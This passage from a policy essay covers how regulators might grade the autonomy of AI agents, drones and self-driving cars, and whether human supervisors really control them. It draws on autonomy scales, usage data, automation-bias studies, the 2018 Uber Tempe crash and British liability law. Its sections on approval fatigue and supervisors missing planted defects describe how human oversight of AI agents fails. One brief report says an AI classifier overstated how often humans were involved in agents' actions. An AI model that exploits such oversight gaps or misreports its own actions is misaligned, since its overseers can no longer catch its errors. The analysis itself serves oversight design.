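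Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each named after the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At L4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a signature. At L5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and switch the agent off. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine one agent with the same model and tools handling the same research request at all five levels. At L2 the user edits the agent's plan directly, at L3 the user comments on the plan and the agent rewrites it, and at L4 the user sees the plan but the agent doesn't wait for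 a response.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents. A system at A.0 acts only as its user dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task automatically, and at A.2 it can do a range of tasks while the user stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs the user's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight at all. The paper separately grades how much the system can change in the world, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle. It rates a Waymo robotaxi A.4 for autonomy and a 2024 version of the AI model Claude with access to software tools A.3, although Claude can handle a wider range of tasks.

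Level numbers don't match from one autonomy scale to another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to Feng's L2. A contract or statute that covers "level 3 and above" without naming the scale could therefore apply to quite different sets of products.

### What a single number leaves out

Autonomy is a matter of degree because a person can hand over some decisions and keep others. To grade the security-testing program's autonomy, a regulator would need to know at least who sets its goal, who approves its steps, how long it runs, how far it can reach, and whether anyone can undo what it does.

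Each of these can vary while the others stay the same. One version of the program might ask for approval before every step but be able to contact any computer on the internet. Another might run unattended for a month inside a sealed copy of the company's network. The second has more autonomy, but most companies would rather have it running on their premises. Running time matters because, as Feng and colleagues point out, small errors can compound over many steps if nobody intervenes.

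Reach and reversibility describe the possible damage, not who decides. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put them in a separate grade called efficacy, from E.0 to E.5. It rises with how much a system can change and with where it acts, from simulations, to action through human intermediaries, to direct action in the physical world. Zheng and colleagues instead build reversibility into ExxonMobil's levels of permitted autonomy. At the middle level, an agent may act without prior approval only if someone can reverse the action or something else limits the harm. A coding agent that saves its changes to a version-control system qualifies because a programmer can restore the old version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant does not.

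A single level that combines autonomy with properties such as reach is convenient for a company whose own reviewers know the products, but separate grades seem safer for a statute. If a manufacturer gives a drone a longer range, separate grades let an inspector see that only its reach has changed, not its autonomy.

### Three products on two scales

Suppose a regulator has to grade the autonomy of three products. The first is a car with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and keeps its speed on the motorway while the driver watches. The second is a coding agent whose user has switched on automatic approval, so it edits files and runs programs without asking and stops only when something blocks it. The third is a camera drone that follows a cyclist around trees after she launches it and taps her image on her phone. While it follows her, the only command she can give it is to stop.

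The table applies the wording of the two general scales to these products, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade alongside.

| Product | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance car | L2, collaborator | A.2 | E.4 |
| Coding agent with automatic approval | L4, approver | A.3 | E.3 |
| Drone that follows a chosen person | L5, observer | A.1 | E.3 |

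The drone is the most autonomous of the three on Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on what the user does while the machine is running, because the cyclist does nothing. It is the least autonomous on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because the lower grades depend on how many tasks the machine can take over and the drone takes over only one.

The grades are also easy to dispute. A lawyer could argue that following a cyclist involves tracking, steering and avoiding obstacles, and that the drone's grade should rise to A.4 because it does all of them alone in good conditions. If the manufacturer added a joystick that let the cyclist take over in flight, the grade could drop as low as L2, even if she never used the joystick.

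These differences would determine who needs a licence. A rule for products at L4 and above would cover the coding agent and the drone, while a rule for products at A.3 and above would cover only the coding agent. Neither would cover the car, even though it is the most likely of the three to kill somebody, which is another reason to grade possible damage separately.

### Whether a machine has a level at all

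Some engineers think such disagreements come from mistakenly treating autonomy as a part of a machine, like an engine. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that autonomy describes how a machine, a task and a situation fit together. For example, a household thermostat works well on its own in a living room but might fail outdoors in Antarctica.

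Researchers distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to cope without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than the agency allowed. Failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth. A machine with much freedom and little ability is more dangerous. A scale that rises only with freedom gives the same grade to competent and incompetent machines that are equally free.

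Bradshaw and colleagues had support from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force had recommended abandoning the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, which change as the mission goes on and often run at the same time, and that people and computers can divide the work differently for each one. For example, a military drone might navigate by itself while an operator controls its camera.

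This is a convincing argument against giving a whole product a single grade, but it doesn't rule out grading. The task force mainly objected to using levels to plan the development of new machines, whereas a legislature needs to sort machines that already exist. SAE International also avoids part of the problem by grading features rather than vehicles, so the same car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking itself. Someone drafting a law can do the same by specifying the function, the conditions and the person's role. The wording "a drone, while following a person outdoors without a connected controller" is clumsy, but two inspectors could probably agree on whether it applied.

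No autonomy grade shows whether a machine is capable enough to handle the freedom it has, so a regulator needs a separate safety test for that.

### How much autonomy people allow in practice

Evidence from AI agents supports the view that autonomy depends on how people use a product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured how long Claude Code worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

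Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each step to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more correction.

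A regulator who had rated Claude Code's autonomy by its default settings would have misjudged a large share of its use, most often among its most experienced users.

The company also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. On the most complex tasks, 67% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest.

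These figures cover only one company's models, and software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions. Claude itself classified the actions, and the researchers found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The data end in early 2026, and agents may well run for longer now.

Staufer and colleagues covered more products in less depth, grading 30 widely used agents on Feng's levels from public documents, without testing them. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and agents that operate a web browser were at L4 or L5. Software for building business agents was at L1 or L2 while the customer was designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by events such as an incoming email. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent alone ranged from L2 to L4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such products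 may not realise when a request will lead to real actions and not just an answer.

They also checked whether each agent had a documented way to pause or stop it, which is perhaps more useful for a rule-maker to know than its autonomy level. Twenty of the 30 did. Four others carried out tasks autonomously but had no documented stop option.

### Why benchmark scores measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that produces a numerical score, which may appeal to a regulator. OSWorld, one benchmark that Feng and colleagues mention, contains 369 tasks on ordinary computer programs. Its score measures how many of these tasks an agent can complete, but not whether the agent asks permission before deleting a file when it works for a customer.

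The gap between ability and practice can be large. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Yet only about one in a thousand runs of Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's five hours is the time a person would need, not the time the model spent working. METR also tested the model in ideal conditions, with no user to interrupt it and no real-world consequences. Still, it would be a serious mistake to read the five hours as the time the agent usually spends unsupervised.

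Feng and colleagues propose a different test, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a helper assists in stages, first approving or rejecting its actions, then giving advice, then sharing the work, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its autonomy level.

This is an improvement, because it records what the person does, but it doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice (these numbers are invented). The agent is at L5 if the pass mark is 65%, L4 if it is 80% and L3 if it is 90%, even though the agent itself is the same. A poor agent that never consults anyone would get a low grade or none, even though its freedom is what should worry a regulator. The test measures how much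 help an agent needs, but a rule about autonomy should also depend on how much supervision the agent gets.

SAE International maintains that no set of tests can conclusively verify a driving feature's level of automation, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A Level 3 system therefore remains at Level 3 even if its user falls asleep. This approach makes sense for an engineering vocabulary, but a regulator who adopts it lets companies classify their own products.

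### One threshold, several tiers or a sliding standard

Once a regulator can grade products by autonomy, the law can use the grades in three ways. One is to set a single threshold that divides products into two groups. This is easy to understand and suits decisions with only two outcomes, such as whether a drone needs authorisation before it flies. But nearly identical products on either side of the threshold can face very different burdens.

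Dividing autonomy into several tiers makes the steps between levels smaller. ExxonMobil uses five tiers for its agents. The company's reviewers choose a permitted level no higher than the agent's capability allows, weighing the risk, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable for a failure. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, they send the agent back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay in the lowest three tiers. However, having more tiers creates more borderline cases for reviewers to argue over, and a company that reviews its own agents has less reason to dispute the result than a manufacturer facing a regulator.

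Under a sliding standard, the law tells companies to take more care as their systems act more independently, without setting fixed thresholds, and a regulator or court judges whether they took enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour the general principle, suggesting periodic review for an agent at A.1 and continuous monitoring with a means of override for one at A.4. A sliding standard can take account of every fact in a case, but a small company may not learn what it should have done until it is sued.

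A law can combine a threshold or a few tiers with a sliding standard. The threshold or tiers suit duties that a company must meet before a product goes on sale, because the company needs to know in advance which duties apply. Courts are better placed to use a sliding standard, since they judge an accident after it happens and have the evidence. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) have proposed basing liability for AI agents on their level of autonomy.

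Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, use examples from medicine and banking to answer the objection that any line on a continuum is arbitrary. Doctors call a person overweight at a body mass index of 25 and obese at 30, although nobody's health changes suddenly at either number. Banks score borrowers on a continuous scale and choose a cut-off for loans, which they raise in bad times and lower in good ones. In both cases the line is useful because people have to make a decision, and they can move it if it works badly. Engin and Hand add that companies cannot plan around rules that change too often.

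The analogy with body mass index is weak because anyone with a scale and a tape measure can check a body mass index, but there is no agreed way to measure autonomy. Regulators would do better to draw the line where a person's job changes. On the driving automation scale, the driver has to supervise the system at Level 2 but not at Level 3. This changes what the law can expect of the driver, so a line between those levels is less arbitrary than a limit of 30 minutes' unsupervised running.

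Anthropic's figures show how quickly a time limit can go out of date. In autumn 2025, fewer than one in a thousand Claude Code runs would have exceeded a 30-minute limit. By January 2026, more than one in a thousand would have. A faster model could also do the same work in 20 minutes and stay under the limit.

### Designing just below the line

Companies have a reason to build products that fall just short of a regulatory threshold. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. It argued that the cars didn't count as autonomous because a person had to monitor them from the driver's seat. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them off the city's streets.

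Under SAE International's standard, a test car with a feature being designed for Level 4 does not count as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. But the level depends on what the manufacturer intends, so a company that says it will always require a watchful driver can keep the Level 2 label, however well the car drives on its own.

Software makes it easier to avoid a rule based on autonomy. If a rule applied to agents that run for more than 30 minutes without approval, a developer could make its agent pause after 29 minutes and show a button marked "continue". The developer could also split a long job among several agents that each run for ten minutes.

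Tiers weaken a company's incentive to keep its product just below a regulatory threshold. Suppose that meeting the rules for highly autonomous products costs $200,000. With a single threshold, a company saves the whole amount by staying just below it. If the same cost rises in four steps of $50,000, staying just below a step saves only $50,000, which may not be enough to justify making the product worse.

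Keeping a product below a legal threshold isn't always evasion, though. If an agent stops for approval before every payment because the law is stricter on agents that don't, and the user reads the request, the law has worked. Anthropic nevertheless advises against laws that require a person to approve every action, because it thinks they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data do show that experienced users give up step-by-step approval. Legislators could instead require that a person be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it in time, which would be harder for a company to satisfy just by adding a button.

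### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The certifier would run its own tests and issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting, so a developer who added a new tool would have to renew it. The certifier might be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit or a company.

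The proposal caps autonomy without making the agent less capable, and it ties the grade to a setting, which addresses part of Bradshaw and colleagues' objection. Under it, a business that hires an agent would also know how much supervision to plan for.

It is difficult to prove that an agent won't exceed its certified level of autonomy. A test can catch an agent acting without the approval it needed, but passing a thousand tests doesn't prove that it will ask next time. Developers who update an agent often would also have to renew its certificate often. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are minor. If developers can choose among companies that sell certificates, they may prefer the least demanding one.

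Autonomy levels are also hard to certify in practice, because many agents cover several levels and users can change the settings. If a certificate gave the highest level that any setting allows, many general-purpose agents would be rated L4 or L5, and buyers would learn very little from the rating. A certificate based only on the factory settings would not cover the autonomy added when a user switches on automatic approval or installs an update after the sale.

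The level also does not measure how dangerous an agent is, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. An L4 agent that can do something harmful after one careless click is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs no click.

A narrower certificate would avoid some of these difficulties. A certifier could confirm that the security-testing program cannot contact any server outside an approved list unless a named employee agrees. A tester can try to break that restriction, which is much easier than establishing a general level of autonomy. The certificate would lapse if the company removed the restriction. After a break-in like the one at the payroll firm, a court could ask whether the restriction was in place and, if not, who had switched it off.

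## Checking whether the human supervisor is really in control

A restriction that a named employee can waive is useful only if that employee would sometimes refuse. Many rules don't require anyone to check this. Under them, a product counts as a mere tool if a person is formally in charge of it, whatever that person does in practice.

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green collected 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for human oversight. Twenty of them restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency might avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve". Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Talks on "meaningful human control" of weapons face the same problem of definition.

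A drafter can ask more specifically whether the supervisor has the information, time, skill, authority and incentive to refuse. Supervision can fail if just one of these is missing. A junior nurse may know that a computer has suggested the wrong dose but have no authority to change it, while the doctor who has the authority may be too busy signing forty other charts to check it.

### Automation bias

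Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Some of the clearest figures come from an experiment on breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in a clinic.

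*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathologists. By its strictest measure, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestion was right. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although it may have made the resulting errors worse.

The experiments measured different things, but the pathologists' first assessments may have helped to protect them. A rule could require supervisors to record their own view before they see the machine's output. This would take some of the time the machine was supposed to save, so the rule suits a few serious decisions better than many small ones.

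### Whether a person improves on the machine

A supervisor who does overrule the machine may overrule it when it is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, which oversight laws usually require.

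The average combines tasks with very different results. In one set of experiments, the AI was equally accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, but people were much better at identifying birds than at spotting fake reviews.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

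Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's reasons or confidence level made no significant difference.

These experiments predate today's AI models, which outperform people at many more tasks. A language model already outperformed physicians in a trial published in 2024. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, about half of the trial's 50 physicians could consult the model about written cases, and they scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.

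The pooled experiments don't show that a good machine needs no supervisor, because they measured average performance. By that measure, a reviewer who spoils a few good decisions but prevents a rare disaster would look like a failure. If a law requires a supervisor in order to prevent disasters, the relevant measure is how many serious errors that person catches.

### Approving the work of AI agents

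The newest experiments measure that more directly by asking people to check work an AI agent has already done. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

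Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in their solution four or five out of five in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent on repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught more defects.

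People who dealt with the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. So a company can't use a log full of clicks to show that its supervisors are attentive.

Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. After testing several designs, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the old display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People often accepted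 a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Both experiments lasted only about an hour, while a real supervisor may approve actions all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving requests stop paying attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this fatigue as a core weakness of approval systems, and that Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions to go to a person. All three companies sell agents, and customers dislike interruptions, so the companies have a commercial reason to favor fewer approvals. Still, experienced Claude Code users often switch to automatic approval, which is consistent with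 the claim about fatigue.

### Taking back control of a car

A person supervising a car may have only seconds to act. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 people let a car drive them on a motorway until it asked them to resume control in a situation that was not an emergency. Half of them took longer than about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds if they had been busy with something else. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 800 metres.

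Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers respond faster in an emergency, but slower if they have been holding a device or looking away from the road. A regulator who sets a minimum warning time should therefore plan for a slow, distracted driver, because a warning only long enough for the typical driver is too short for half of all drivers.

A driver who gets a warning at least knows that something is wrong, but a safety driver in a test car may have to notice the danger without one.

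### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if the driving system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would cross its path. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator instead. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before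 impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, although NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that she was looking at work messages on a second phone.

The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had a clear view and could have braked at any time. On paper, she was well qualified. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had supervised the car on the route 73 times while it drove itself.

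But Uber had given the operator little reason to stay alert. Managers rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at her seat, even though they had caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

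The NTSB said that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. It nevertheless gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges against Vasquez but not Uber. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and later withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona.

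### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

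The description fits Vasquez only in part, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road. It does capture how differently the law treated her and the company, which had removed her colleague from the car and disabled its automatic emergency braking. Companies can also be held responsible, as in the 2025 Benavides case, where a Florida jury put part of the blame on the carmaker Tesla.

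Green discusses a case in which the people in charge had a larger share of responsibility. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The three companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief's department had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

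Green argues that requiring human oversight persuades the public to accept systems it would otherwise distrust, because it promises that a person will check every result. If the system then fails, that person can be blamed. For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing, partly because judges remain free to disagree with it. Green replies that people often defer to such scores without realising it, and that American judges who overrule similar scores often do so to detain people the software recommended releasing. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they don't trust without frequent human corrections.

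A poor check is sometimes better than none when a system is already in use, since removing the reviewer wouldn't make the system any more accurate. This is a weaker argument for adopting a new system if the reviewer's presence is what made it seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

The same reasoning applies to a rule that exempts a product because a person supervises it. The employer usually decides how many approvals that person must handle and what appears on the screen. Reed and colleagues therefore hold that a regulated firm remains responsible for training its staff and organising their work so that they don't rubber-stamp an AI system's recommendations.

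### When supervision catches errors

Human supervision can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls about possible child neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. A fault caused it to show some wrong scores for a time, and an evaluation that Green cites found that staff overrode many of them. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

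Skill helps too. In the coding experiment, beginners dealt with 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced ones with 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast imaging, likewise found that trainees with more medical training were much less prone to automation bias. An employer therefore can't replace a knowledgeable supervisor with someone who only knows how to operate the agent.

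People also check more carefully just after they have seen the machine fail. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had failed obviously, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning at the start of a shift won't keep people alert until the end.

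Airport scanners sometimes add the image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, which keeps screeners watchful and records how many of these weapons they notice. An employer could test people who supervise AI agents in the same way, by occasionally inserting a harmful request that the computer won't carry out even if they approve it.

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, so that a brief lapse in attention was less likely to be fatal.

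### A test for an effective supervisor

A regulator or court could ask six questions before it accepts that a person is in control:

1. Information: can the supervisor see what the action will do, without relying only on the machine's own account?
2. Time: is there enough to check the action before it takes effect?
3. Skill: does the supervisor know the work well enough to recognise a mistake?
4. Authority: can the supervisor refuse without asking anyone else?
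5. Incentive: does refusing cost the supervisor more than approving?
6. Results: what share of planted errors does the supervisor catch?

Suppose an analyst supervises the security-testing program and approves 400 of its actions in an eight-hour day. With no breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each.

The program requests permission to contact a server and includes a sensible reason. If the screen shows only the server's numerical address, the analyst can't tell that it belongs to the payroll provider. She needs a list of the company's own servers, or some other record that the program didn't write.

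With such a list, 72 seconds is plenty of time to check an address but far too little to check a new piece of attack code. In the coding experiment, the tasks in which people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, and at that pace she could review about 44 a day. The comparison is rough because that time included instructing the agent and repairing its work.

The company could let her spend more time on some actions than on others. If 380 of the actions are routine and take 15 seconds each, they take up 95 minutes. After an hour of breaks, she would have about 16 minutes for each of the remaining 20. But if the program selects those 20, she may never look closely at an action it has misjudged. It is safer to select them by a fixed rule, such as requiring a full review before any contact with a server outside the company.

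A supervisor may have run security tests herself for years and have the power to stop the one she is overseeing, and still approve too much. If approval takes one click, while a refusal requires a written explanation and delays a report her manager wants by Friday, she has a good reason to approve.

The company can measure how many harmful requests she catches by planting one a day for 20 working days. If she catches 18, her true rate is probably between 68% and 99%, so a month of testing is enough to identify a very poor supervisor but not to confirm an excellent one. The rate matters because small failures add up. If 1% of the program's actions were harmful (an invented figure), she would face four a day. If she caught 39% of them, the success rate in the coding experiment, she would miss more than two a day. If she caught 90%, she would miss about two a week.

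An analyst who spends 72 seconds on every action could pass this test for simple address checks but fail it for attack code. The law could then treat the program as supervised when it contacts a listed server and as acting alone when it runs new code. If that code did damage, the analyst's click on "approve" should not be enough to shift the blame to her from the company that set the pace.

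## Assigning liability when a vehicle drives itself

Under British law, liability for how a car drives depends on whether somebody needs to watch it. A person who must watch the car still has a driver's duties. If nobody needs to watch it, the car's insurer must pay for a crash. Once the latest legislation takes effect, the person in the driving seat will also be safe from prosecution for how the car drove. Few other autonomous machines have rules this specific.

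### How the British scheme pays victims

Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 applies when a car on an official list is "driving itself", meaning that nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. If the car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective.

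Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a motorcyclist runs into the back of it and suffers £200,000 of losses. The car's insurer pays him, but if a court finds him a quarter to blame for following too closely, the insurer pays only £150,000. It can then claim that money from anyone else who is liable to the motorcyclist, such as the manufacturer if the software was defective. The Act doesn't change the manufacturer's own liability, but it lets the motorcyclist be paid without waiting for the insurer and the manufacturer to resolve any dispute about the software.

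The insurer must also compensate people inside the car, including the person who would otherwise have been driving. The exceptions mostly concern things that person still controls. An insurer owes nothing to someone who caused the accident entirely by negligently letting the car start driving itself, for example by switching the system on in fog it could not handle. A policy may also refuse to cover an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer would still have to pay the motorcyclist in those cases, but could recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allowed.

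These provisions took effect in April 2021, but the government had not listed any vehicles by the time Parliament passed a second statute in 2024.

### The person in the driving seat

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is the person who sits where they could take control while an authorised car drives itself. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, the company responsible for the self-driving system may instead face a financial penalty or lose its authorisation.

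The user still has some of a driver's duties. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *Why is the AV Act important?*, lists paying tolls and parking charges, making sure passengers wear seatbelts, and staying off a mobile phone. The immunity doesn't cover the user's condition or qualifications, so the police can still prosecute someone who is drunk or has no licence. Anyone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't also loses the immunity.

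The remaining duties return when the car hands back control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the car's request a "transition demand", and ministers must set requirements for each stage of it:

1. The car signals in a way that any lawful user can notice, including users with disabilities.
2. It keeps driving safely and legally for a "transition period" long enough for the user to get ready and take over.
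3. It signals again when the period ends.
4. If the user still hasn't taken over, it deals with the situation safely, for instance by coming to a stop.

The immunity lasts until the end of the transition period. After that, the user is liable for offences as a driver would be, except for those that result from the car's failure to handle the missed handover safely. The user also has some protection just after a successful handover. If the car was speeding when it gave back control, the user isn't guilty of speeding during the moment it takes to slow down, provided they drive as a careful and competent driver would.

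Much depends on the length of the transition period, which the Act does not specify in seconds. Even 20 seconds would have been too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study. A user who claims the immunity must also prove that the period had not run out, so the outcome will often depend on the car's records.

No court has applied these rules, because the immunity is not yet in force. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Ministers first need a statement of safety principles, and their consultation on a draft closed in September 2026. Driverless passenger services are further ahead. The Department for Transport planned small pilots without a safety driver in England from spring 2026, and the permit rules came into force on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated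 Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026).

### Germany and California

Germany reached a similar result through a much older rule. Since 1909 the keeper of a motor vehicle has been strictly liable for injuries caused by its operation, except when they result from extraordinary outside events. The keeper is the person who has the use of the car and must maintain it. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, a study of the German system, distinguishes the keeper from the titleholder, who formally owns the car and may be a leasing company. A victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which can pursue the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

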